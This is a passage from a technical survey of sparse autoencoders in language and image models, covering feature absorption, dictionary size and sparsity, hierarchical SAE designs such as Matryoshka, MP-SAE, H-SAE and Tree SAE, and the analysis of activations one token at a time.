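When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. However, several latents can share a counterpart under this measure, and the two dictionaries can still differ considerably. In the dog example, the absorbed latent along $p + c$ has a similarity of 0.71 with $c$, so an SAE with absorption and one without it would appear to agree completely.

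Agreement between two runs wouldn't prove that their latents are right, because runs with the same penalty can be wrong in the same way. If the runs disagree, at least one of them hasn't recovered the network's own features, so any latent that appears in only one run warrants caution.

### Do the general latents come back?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (October 2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting is a temporary problem. In their theory, a network has a fixed set of basic features, called atoms, and each input contains at most $K$ of them. As the dictionary grows, it recovers more atoms, starting with the most common.

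Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all atoms except the $m$ most common. They prove that a good enough dictionary of size $m$ approximately recovers every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on the dictionary size. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the guaranteed number grows only with $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary four times as large is sure to recover about twice as many atoms. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more than this.

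They tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different sets of texts shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while at most 15% of principal components were shared.

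These results are evidence against the view that every increase in size produces an entirely new dictionary. But the researchers again treated a similarity of 0.7 as a match, so they can't rule out absorption.

The more relevant experiment used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, places and biological species. For each concept at each level, Peng and colleagues chose the latent and activation threshold with the highest F1 on one set of texts, then measured their F1 on another. Average F1 was highest in autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level, from the most general concepts to the most specific.

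Absorption lowers F1 noticeably only if it affects many cases. A latent that has no false positives but misses 30% of its cases has an F1 of 0.82. If it misses 1%, its F1 is 0.995. A single word such as "short" makes up a tiny fraction of the words that start with S, so a latent could have many such exceptions and still score well. Since the researchers chose the threshold to maximize F1, a latent that is only weakly active on some children could also score well.

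For the letter "a", they also report recall separately for several two-letter prefixes, which is a much better test for absorption. The table shows the percentage of cases with each prefix in which the general "a" latent was active.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96.2 | 87.7 | 99.3 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 38.8 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 98.0 |

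In the middle row, "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, while "ah" doesn't. The general latent is reliable only for "ah", as absorption predicts. In the largest dictionary, all four prefixes have their own latents, but the general one is still active on nearly every case.

The decoder vectors support the same conclusion. If two specific latents have both absorbed the same parent, their vectors share its direction and so resemble each other. Among the latents selected for "a" prefixes, the median similarity was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. This is good evidence that the larger SAE has mostly separated the parent from these children. It doesn't rule out absorption by latents for individual words, which could account for some of the remaining misses.

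### Dictionary size or sparsity?

As Peng and colleagues increased the number of latents, they also raised the number allowed to be active per text, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest. When they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the drop in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

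This is broadly consistent with the first-letter results, because Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs as well as wider ones. If an SAE has a tight limit on active latents, absorbing "animal" into "dog" lets it use one fewer. This has no benefit when the limit is high enough for all the features in a text.

Removing the incentive doesn't by itself make the separate latents the only solution. If $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the strengths of "animal" and "dog", then

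$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p - z_c)\,p + z_c\,(p + c).$$

The right-hand side is the absorbed version, which uses no more latents than the left. Latents can't have negative activations, so the absorbed version works only if the animal feature is always at least as strong as the dog feature. Peng and colleagues rule this version out by assuming in their proof that a child feature (dog) can be stronger than its parent (animal). Their guarantee therefore depends on how feature strengths vary in real networks, and a penalty that keeps rewarding fewer or weaker activations could still produce partial absorption.

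They also extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from the largest Gemini SAE by looking for latents that are active together. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. The list shows that parents and children can coexist, but not how often they do, because it leaves out any parent latent that is inactive on the child.

All of this evidence comes from embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. That test matters because most circuit research uses activations at individual tokens, where a latent for one word has more opportunity to absorb the word's general properties.

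### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Results on synthetic data are less encouraging. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with an average of at most about eight features active at once. The experiment followed a plan from the MAIS research agenda and varied the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size and the fraction of features that belong to parent-child pairs.

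In 200 training runs, which covered 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, no SAE recovered all 256 features. Plascencia counted a feature as recovered if it had its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. The best combination of settings recovered 3.6% of the features on average. The SAEs still reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but they used 10 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features, and this ratio rose in proportion to dictionary size.

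Plascencia tried training for twice as long in one combination, and it made almost no difference. Using a faster training method, Plascencia then covered all 165 combinations in another 3,300 runs, again without a full recovery. In a third of these, the dictionary had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered all 256 features, but the rest had enough latents.

None of the SAEs merged a parent and child the way the dog example predicts, either. According to Plascencia, the MAIS agenda proves that the best possible dictionary for two such features has one latent for the parent and one for their sum, which is the absorbed solution. The trained SAEs reached neither this solution nor the correct one, so a proof about the best dictionary may not describe what training finds.

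However, the experiment provides little evidence about hierarchy. Recovery failed just as badly when no features were nested, and the fraction of nested pairs made little difference. Nested children were also 32 times rarer than other features, so even the small differences could be due to rarity.

The data may be too hard for this kind of SAE. Suppose each latent's encoder vector matches one of the true features. Because the directions overlap, the eight or so active features add noise to every latent's input, with a standard deviation of about 0.54. The weakest active feature contributes only 1. At a threshold of 1, roughly eight inactive features would also pass, about as many as are active. A trained encoder can do better, but it still can't search for the combination of features that best fits the input.

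The two papers also used different SAEs. Plascencia's have an L1 penalty, while those of Peng and colleagues allow a fixed number of active latents. The L1 penalty is known to shrink latent activations, which may explain why recovery got worse when the penalty was strongest. The two papers' results are compatible, but the negative one weakens a common argument for SAEs, that a dictionary must be roughly right if it reconstructs the activations well.

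### What one dictionary size can show about granularity

A latent that tracks a labelled concept on new texts shows that the activation contains information at that level of detail. If the latent doesn't fire on a particular example, that is much weaker evidence that the concept is missing there, because a more specific latent may have absorbed it. A linear probe can help to distinguish absorption from a missing concept if the researcher checks recall separately for each child concept, as with the prefixes of "a".

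No dictionary size is best for every purpose. Leask and colleagues measured how well the single best latent identified known properties in eight datasets, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. The effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. When they removed latents to erase one concept without affecting others, larger dictionaries generally did worse. Chanin and colleagues could more reliably change the first letter that Gemma named with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Even with the smaller dictionary, the change worked completely on some words and not at all on others.

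Comparing several dictionary sizes is more informative, but only if the researcher also varies the number of active latents. Otherwise, the sparsity setting could be the reason a general latent disappears in a larger dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs and other designs with built-in levels instead make the hierarchy part of training.

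## Do sparse autoencoders built with levels recover the hierarchy?

In an ordinary SAE, the "dog" latent can absorb the "animal" feature because this makes the code sparser without harming the reconstruction. Several newer designs change the loss, the encoder or the structure of the dictionary so that a general latent stays active alongside the specific ones.

### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cutoffs $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. The latents before each cutoff have to reconstruct the activation without any of the later ones:

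$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \Big\| x - \Big(b + \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i\Big) \Big\|^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard extra term that discourages latents from never activating. Each latent has the same activation $z_i$ in every term, so an "animal" latent can't be active on dogs in the small dictionary but inactive on them in the large one.

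The dog example shows why this works against absorption. As before, 70% of the inputs are $p$ (an animal other than a dog) and 30% are $p + c$ (a dog). Suppose the first cutoff comes after one latent and the second after two. If the first latent points along $p$ and is active on every animal, the first reconstruction lacks only $c$ on dogs, so the average squared error is $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$. If the first latent is inactive on dogs, the reconstruction lacks all of $p + c$, which has a squared length of 2, so the error is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. Adding the second latent brings the error to zero in both cases, so only the nested term is lower without absorption.

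### The tilted parent

The same term also has a drawback, because $p$ is not the best direction for a single latent. The best one is the top eigenvector of the average of $xx^\top$, which in the coordinates $(p, c)$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two eigenvalues add up to 1.30 and the larger is 1.11, so the remaining error is only 0.19. The larger one's eigenvector points about 20 degrees away from $p$ towards $c$. A latent with this direction mixes the two features and activates at 1.28 on dogs and 0.94 on other animals.

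The second latent reduces the tilt without removing it. A tilted first latent adds a little "dog" to the reconstruction of every other animal, and the second latent can't subtract it, because activations can't be negative. If both errors count equally, the best compromise is a tilt of about 12 degrees:

| First latent | Error with one latent | Error with both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $p$, inactive on dogs | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
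| Along $p$, active on all animals | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tilted 20° towards $c$ | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Tilted 12° towards $c$ | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

These figures leave out the offset $b$. If every input showed an animal, the offset could represent "animal" and the first latent could represent "dog", with no error. In a realistic dataset most inputs show no animal, so the offset stays close to zero in these directions and the figures hold approximately.

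The loss has two other limits. First, it discourages absorption only when a cutoff separates the parent from the child. Otherwise, every term includes both or neither, and training again favors absorption. Second, the early latents are the ones that reduce the error most, and these need not be the most general. A latent with activation $a$ on a fraction $q$ of inputs reduces the error by about $qa^2$. A specific feature with a strength of 1 on 5% of inputs therefore reduces it by 0.05, while a general one with a strength of 0.5 on 10% reduces it by 0.025.

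### How well nesting works in language models

Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with cutoffs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full size. With an average of 40 active latents per token, its absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, which has the same limit on active latents but no nesting. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

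The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, down from 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the nested SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions were about as good as with the other SAEs, at least when many latents were active. The nested SAE was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and unlike most alternatives, it maintained or improved its quality as the dictionary grew.

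In a smaller experiment, on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general one no longer activated on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female names still activated on both.

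This is good evidence that nesting greatly reduces the absorption of first letters. It is weaker evidence about tilt, because a latent can be active on every word that starts with S and still point partly towards the most common of those words. On synthetic data with known directions, the Matryoshka decoder vectors matched the true features apart from small leftover similarities, which is roughly what a slight tilt would produce.

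### Explaining the activation one latent at a time

Another approach keeps the same loss but changes how the SAE chooses its latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* starts from the geometry of Park and colleagues, which it calls conditional orthogonality. In this geometry, only concepts at different levels need orthogonal directions, so the directions for "dog" and "cat" can be similar while both are orthogonal to the direction for "animal".

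The proposed design, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once. Matching pursuit starts with the residual $r = x - b_{\text{pre}}$, the part of the activation still to explain, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent $j$ whose decoder vector has the largest inner product with $r$.
2. Add that inner product, $D_j^\top r$, to the latent's activation.
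3. Subtract the explained part, so that $r$ becomes $r - (D_j^\top r)D_j$.

After each round, the residual is exactly orthogonal to the latent just chosen. It could overlap with latents from earlier rounds, but in practice it is nearly orthogonal to those too. Because each choice depends on earlier choices, the encoder can find features that no single weighted sum of the activation would reveal.

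Researchers compared MP-SAE with three other types of sparse autoencoder on synthetic data with 20 known concepts in two levels. There were 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. The researchers varied how much concepts at the same level overlapped, and measured separately how well each dictionary preserved the similarities within a level and the separation between levels.

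When the overlap was small, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs reproduced the similarities within a level but aligned children with their parents, as absorption predicts. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but distorted the relations between siblings, whose decoder vectors pointed partly away from each other. Only MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure. When the overlap was large, MP-SAE also became less accurate on both measures, and at the extreme it preserved the levels but became less accurate on the similarities within them.

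A tilt in the parent latent may explain what happened to the siblings. Suppose the parent latent points along $p + 0.2(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)$, slightly towards each of its three children. On an input $p + c_1$, subtracting the parent leaves $0.8c_1 - 0.2c_2 - 0.2c_3$, which the first child's latent has to represent. On an input $p + c_2$, the second child's latent has to represent $-0.2c_1 + 0.8c_2 - 0.2c_3$. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.39, although the children's true directions are perpendicular.

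### Why matching pursuit doesn't prevent absorption

The success on synthetic data is surprising in one respect, because choosing latents one at a time does not discourage absorption. In the dog example, suppose the dictionary contains $p$ and the absorbed direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. Their inner products with a dog input are 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit picks the absorbed latent first. This leaves a residual of zero, so the "animal" latent $p$ never activates. With separate latents for $p$ and $c$, the same input takes two rounds. If the number of rounds is limited, the absorbed dictionary has the advantage, as it does in an ordinary SAE.

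Results on a language model fit this argument. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained several types of sparse autoencoder on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, each with about 24,000 latents. MP-SAE had the best reconstructions, but it was much worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on both absorption and splitting. Its latents also scored lowest on an automated test of interpretability.

On image models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* also found that MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents, using the final layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and two other models. Directions in the MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more than those in ordinary SAEs, but the latents active together on one input overlapped less. This lower overlap follows partly from the algorithm, because once it has subtracted one latent's contribution, little remains for a similar latent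 to reconstruct. MP-SAE also found more latents that respond to both images and captions, whereas ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each.

The paper presents MP-SAE as a tool for studying one kind of structure, not as a generally better SAE, and warns that it may work poorly on flat or entangled representations. The synthetic test shows that matching pursuit can recover a hierarchy with the assumed geometry. Real activations may not have that geometry, and even if they do, the SAE may learn a different dictionary.

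### A small dictionary for each parent

Neither design says which latent is the parent of which, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the relation into the dictionary. In their H-SAE, each top-level latent has its own small SAE for more specific concepts. If $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of active top-level latents, the reconstruction is

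$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \Big).$$

The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ maps the activation to a space of four or eight dimensions, where the small SAE picks one of 16 or 64 children, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. The formula uses the same geometry as Park and colleagues, in which "corgi" is the sum of "dog" and a second vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. An extra loss term trains the top-level latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, much as in a two-level Matryoshka SAE.

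A child latent can be active only when its parent is, so it can never be active in the parent's place. Absorption can still happen between two top-level latents. If "animal" and "dog" are both at the top level, the structure doesn't keep "animal" active on dogs. Allowing only one active child per parent at a time also fits some concepts better than others. A dog usually has one breed, but a text about marriage can be about both an engagement and a divorce.

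Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. They found less absorption of first letters than in ordinary SAEs, and it increased more slowly with dictionary size. The latents also depended less on language. They compared the eight most active latents on the last token of a sentence with the eight most active on the last token of its French translation. On average, 8.4 of the 16 were not shared, compared with 9.8 in an ordinary SAE.

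H-SAEs also reconstructed the activations much better. Part of this gain may come from having more active latents, since an H-SAE with 32 active parents can also have 32 active children, while the ordinary SAEs had 32 active latents in total.

The evidence that H-SAE learns a meaningful hierarchy consists of examples. One parent feature for airports has children for American airports, airport size and the word "airport" itself. A parent for the Bay Area has a child for Stanford, and one for marriage has a child for divorce. These groups are sensible, but Stanford isn't a kind of Bay Area and divorce isn't a kind of marriage. The architecture only requires a child to occur with its parent, which many relations other than "is a kind of" satisfy.

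### A stricter definition of parent and child

Cao and colleagues argue that occurring together is too weak a criterion for calling one latent the parent of another. The usual rule, which they call activation coverage, requires only that the parent be active in nearly all the cases where the child is. A latent that is active very often will therefore count as the parent of many unrelated latents. In one of their SAEs, a latent with no recognisable meaning was active on 20% of tokens and perfectly covered many specific latents. Weak activations cause similar mistakes. A latent for times such as "today" and "morning" covered one for "Republican" and "Democrat" only because it was always slightly active on those words.

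They therefore add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the cases in which the child is active, and take the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child concept. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder vectors of parent and child, all of length 1, the score is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^{*\top} d_c,\; d_c^{*\top} d_p\big).$$

Both latents have to point partly along the concept, so that both help to reconstruct it. In the dog example, the concept lies along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. Correct latents along $p$ and $c$ each have a similarity of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71. A parent latent unrelated to dogs would bring the score close to zero.

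The score isn't sufficient by itself either. In the absorbed solution, the dog latent has a similarity of 1 and the animal latent has 0.71, so the score is again 0.71. But the animal latent is inactive on every dog, and only coverage detects that failure. Cao and colleagues give another case where coverage is necessary. The probe for a latent about Mondays was more similar to a latent for number prefixes, which is active on "Mon" and "Poly", than to the general latent for times.

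The Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four levels and gives every latent below the first level a possible parent at a higher level. It sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive, which guarantees coverage. A nested loss like that of the Matryoshka SAE makes the pair more likely to meet the reconstruction condition. Every few thousand training steps, the method reassigns children that have stopped activating to parents whose inputs still have large errors.

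On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAE was about as good as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed the activations better. Cao and colleagues then tested candidate parent-child pairs by training a probe for each child and checking whether both latents in the pair were among the five most similar to the probe's direction. Substantially more pairs passed for Tree SAEs than for any other type. The advantage remained when they ignored the built-in tree and searched for pairs by co-activation. This is encouraging, but the test measures nearly the same property that the loss was designed to produce, so it doesn't independently show that people would recognise the pairs as general and specific concepts.

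Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the tree still contains pairs that violate the reconstruction condition, and that its rigid structure leaves more latents permanently inactive than in other SAEs. In one run with four levels, reassigning children brought the share of inactive latents almost to zero, compared with 8% on one level without reassignment. But that run also used an auxiliary loss on every level. For the main results they used it only on the first, which improved reconstruction but left more latents inactive. They suggest replacing the strict gate with a gradual one.

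### Concepts of concepts

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, look for the general concepts in the dictionary itself. A first SAE decomposes activations from a model that processes images and text. A second SAE takes the decoder vectors $w_j$ of the first as its inputs and reconstructs each one from a few directions of its own. The training loss adds the two together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1(x) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_2(w_1, \dots, w_n).$$

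If the vectors for "truck" and "jeep" share a component, the second SAE can represent it with one latent for "vehicle". This resembles the meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues, which broke the latent for Einstein into components, including ones for scientists and Germany. But Zhao and colleagues train both SAEs together, so the second can influence which directions the first learns.

Zhao and colleagues also explain why they don't simply feed the code of one SAE into another. If the first code has six active latents out of 1,000 and the second has two out of 500, the second can't distinguish all the combinations in the first, because there are over $10^{15}$ of them and only about 125,000 possible pairs in the second. The strengths of the two active latents can carry some extra information, but Zhao and colleagues prove that this isn't enough for accurate reconstruction under certain limits on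 the size and sensitivity of the code. They also criticise Matryoshka SAEs because every later group reuses the early latents, so an error in a general concept can spread to the specific ones.

Zhao and colleagues report that SAE++ found more coherent groups of visual concepts in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA than other SAEs did. They also report that changing a whole group of latents steered the models' outputs effectively.

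However, the method depends on an assumption that conflicts with conditional orthogonality. If the first SAE has separated its features correctly, the latent for "dog" points along $c$, which is perpendicular to "animal". The second SAE then has no "animal" component to link the latents for "dog" and "cat". If both latents have absorbed "animal", they share that component and the second SAE can find it. So SAE++ may work best on the dictionaries that the other designs are meant to avoid. Correctly separated latents for "dog" and "cat" might still share something else, since directions at the same level can overlap, but this need not be the direction that the network uses for "animal".

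### An independent comparison

Most of these results come from the groups that proposed the methods, and each group used its own tests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares six types of SAE on the same data with the same measures. The SAEs had about 6,100 latents each and were trained on image activations from three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a small multimodal model from Google). The comparison doesn't include Tree SAE or SAE++.

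The first measure estimates how coherent a latent is. Let $e_i$ be the encoder's vector for image $i$, and $\tilde{a}_i$ the latent's activation on that image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The coherence is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the latent:

$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_i \tilde{a}_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_i \tilde{a}_j}.$$

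The other six measures concern parents and children:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | Is the parent less coherent than the child, as a more general concept should be? |
| Sibling similarity | Do images for the different children resemble one another? |
| Implication | How often is the parent active when the child is? |
| Dominance | When both are active, how often is the parent at least as strong? |
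| Refinement | How often does an active parent have at least one active child? |
| Correlation | Does the parent's activation rise with that of its strongest child? |

None of these requires a list of the correct concepts. As a check, Grandien and colleagues applied the first three to the class hierarchy of ImageNet. The parent class was less coherent than the child class in 94% of pairs, so the measure of abstractness works when the concepts are clear.

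Only H-SAE has an explicit hierarchy. For the others, the researchers connected two latents if the first was active in at least 90% of the cases where the second was, weighted by activation strength. They then removed small isolated groups and latents with too many children.

### What the comparison found

An ordinary TopK SAE already contained a plausible hierarchy. On CLIP, about a third of its latents became part of the graph, with good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. Its main weakness was that parents often activated more weakly than their children, and many were active when none of their children were.

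The Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues had more consistent activations, but its latents were mostly abstract, with almost no difference in coherence between parents and children. A different Matryoshka design keeps one dictionary and nests the number of active latents, so that the 64 strongest latents have to reconstruct the input, then the 128 strongest, and so on. It did better, and was the only type to produce many chains of more than two levels. In one chain, the latent for birds had a child for chickens, which in turn had children for roosters, hens and eggs. But around 1,700 of its latents on CLIP overlapped heavily with a sibling, mostly in the lower levels, so some of the apparent depth may consist of near-duplicates.

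In H-SAE, parents and children were consistently active together, as the architecture ensures, but in nearly all pairs the parent was more specific than the child. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the children, many of which responded to images with no recognisable theme. The measure counts an incoherent latent as abstract, so the result means that the structure of parents and children didn't produce meaningful children, at least on images, not that H-SAE learned the right hierarchy with its levels reversed. Muchane and colleagues worked with text, where their examples look better.

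H-SAE also lost its advantage in reconstruction when every type of SAE had the same number of active latents. On CLIP it left 11.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.0% for the ordinary SAE, and on DINOv2 it left 26.5%, compared with 20.3%. The total number of latents was also nearly equal in these comparisons, whereas the H-SAEs trained on text had many extra child latents.

MP-SAE's graph on CLIP was empty because no latent was reliably active whenever another was. Choosing pairs another way did yield a graph, but in 97% of its pairs the supposed parent was no more abstract than the child. The method requires parents and children to be active together, so an empty graph doesn't prove that the dictionary has no hierarchy. But if the dictionary had separate latents for "animal" and "dog", we would expect them to be active together, so the synthetic result doesn't seem to carry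 over to CLIP.

### Soft absorption

Connecting only latents that are active together removes most cases of ordinary absorption before the measurements begin. Grandien and colleagues still found a weaker version, which they call soft absorption, where the parent remains active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

Suppose the dog latent has activations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four images, and the animal latent has 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Implication is perfect, because the animal latent is active on every image. Dominance is 75%. But the correlation is −1, because the animal activation falls by 0.1 each time the dog activation rises by 0.2. A researcher who used the animal latent to measure how strongly the network represents "animal" would rank the images in exactly the wrong order.

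Every type of SAE with a graph had many parents with a negative correlation, although the average correlations were positive. This fits the earlier result that absorption can be partial. Nesting penalizes a parent for being inactive, but a small reduction in its activation increases the error only slightly.

Some negative correlations may instead come from the encoder. If its vectors all have roughly the same length, a stronger "dog" component leaves less room for "animal", and an accurate SAE would show both changes. Grandien and colleagues also note that a child can reasonably be stronger than its parent, as when a photograph clearly shows an egg but not that it came from a chicken. But the differences between types of SAE were similar for all three encoders, so the training method probably causes much of the problem. Grandien and colleagues suggest accepting a less sparse code if its latents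 behave more consistently.

### Levels within a single layer

At best, all these methods recover the relation between general and specific concepts within one layer. When H-SAE represents "corgi" as "dog" plus something more specific, it adds two vectors at that layer, but this doesn't show how the network computed either vector.

The gates in Tree SAE make a child feature depend on its parent within the SAE, which looks more like a computation but doesn't show that the network has the same dependence. If a researcher turns off "animal" in the SAE, "dog" disappears from the reconstruction even if the network computes the two separately.

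The 90% rule can also confuse parts with broader categories. Suppose 95% of the photographs that activate a car latent show wheels, but only 40% of the photographs that activate a wheel latent show cars. The rule would make "wheel" the parent of "car", even though a car is not a kind of wheel. The reconstruction condition might not prevent this, because a probe for cars can also learn to use the wheel direction. In InceptionV1, the wheel detectors do feed the car detector, so the edge from "wheel" to "car" would happen to match the direction of the computation. But the rule would also make "animal" the parent of "dog" in a network that detects dogs first and uses those detections to detect animals.

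## What is lost when each token position is analysed alone?

Most probes, and even SAEs with built-in levels, process each token's activation separately. A property of a whole passage, such as its topic, therefore has to be readable at every token, where it competes with everything the network represents about the current word.

Suppose that along one direction in activation space, the topic adds 1 at every token of a text about music and −1 at every token of a text about sport. The words themselves alternately add 3 and −3:

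| | Word adds 3 | Word adds −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 4 | −2 |
| Sport | 2 | −4 |

A threshold on one token gets at most three of these four cases right, which is 75% accuracy if the cases are equally common. For example, answering "music" for values above 3 misclassifies the music token with value −2. The average of two neighbouring tokens is 1 for music and −1 for sport, so a threshold of 0 on the average classifies every case correctly.

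A nonlinear classifier could recover the topic from one token here, because the four values all differ. That is harder with real words, which add a much wider range of values. Real words also don't alternate regularly, but averaging over more tokens still works. If each word adds 3 or −3 at random, the average of 36 tokens identifies the topic about 98% of the time.

Averaging, however, removes information about individual words. In the sentence about Mozart's quartet, an average would keep the topic "classical music" but make it harder to tell what "it" refers to.

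### Filtering activations along the text

An average keeps only the slowest variation in a signal. Tamkin and colleagues separated the faster variation too, using the discrete cosine transform. It rewrites a neuron's activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$ along a text of $N$ tokens as a sum of waves, numbered from 0 to $N-1$, where wave $k$ has the weight

$$c_k = \sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t \cos\frac{(2t-1)\,k\,\pi}{2N}.$$

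For two music tokens with values 4 and −2, the weights are $c_0 = 2$ and $c_1 \approx 4.2$. For two sport tokens with values 2 and −4, they are $c_0 = -2$ and $c_1 \approx 4.2$. The slow wave's weight, $c_0$, reflects the topic, and the fast wave's weight, $c_1$, reflects the alternation between words. Setting $c_1$ to zero and reversing the transform gives 1 at both music tokens.

Wave $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles over the text, so in a text of 512 tokens it repeats every $1024/k$ tokens. The periods that Tamkin and colleagues give for their five bands are about four times shorter than this formula implies:

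| Band | Values of $k$ | Stated period in tokens | Period from the formula | Task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Clause | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 | |
| Sentence | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | Dialogue act |
| Paragraph | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | |
| Document | 0–1 | Over 256 | 1,024 or more | Topic |

The stated period for the word band can't be right, because a wave measured once per token can't have a period shorter than two tokens. The probing results still hold, since the filters depend only on $k$. But the "word" band also includes changes over whole phrases.

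A dialogue act is the function of an utterance, such as an apology or a hedge. Probes predicted it from the middle frequency band about as well as from the unfiltered activations. For part of speech, probes did worse with even the best band than with the unfiltered activations, so slower variation across tokens must carry some of that information.

The filter mixes information from the whole text into each token's activation. A probe on the slowest band is therefore close to a probe on the document's average activation, which would explain why it identified topics better than a probe on the unfiltered activations.

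Tamkin and colleagues also put the filters into BERT itself. Their "prism layer" divides the neurons of the last layer into five groups and restricts each group to one band. After this model was trained further, probes on it identified the topic with 51.0% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for a BERT trained further on the same data without the filters. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 54.0% for dialogue acts and fell from 95.9% to 94.4% for part of speech. The model was also better at predicting words in the middle of a gap of 100 masked tokens, where only distant context could help.

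The groups specialised strongly. The slowest group gave 45.1% accuracy on topic and 16.8% on part of speech. The fastest gave 84.1% on part of speech and 5.3% on topic, about chance level for 20 topics.

### What the SAE loss leaves out

Unlike a filter, which only separates timescales, an SAE identifies individual features. But its loss is a sum of separate terms for each token, so shuffling the tokens after recording their activations would leave the loss unchanged. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe this as a Bayesian prior that the codes at different tokens are independent and come from the same distribution.

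They find that language model activations violate both assumptions. Up to 80% of the variance in an activation lies in the space spanned by the activations at the previous 500 tokens. The activations also occupy more dimensions as the text goes on, which suggests that later tokens need more latents than early ones.

Analysing each token position alone is less damaging than it sounds, because attention has already brought context into each activation. An SAE can therefore produce similar codes at neighbouring tokens even though its loss doesn't reward this. Some SAEs also limit only the average number of active latents, so they can use more latents on later tokens.

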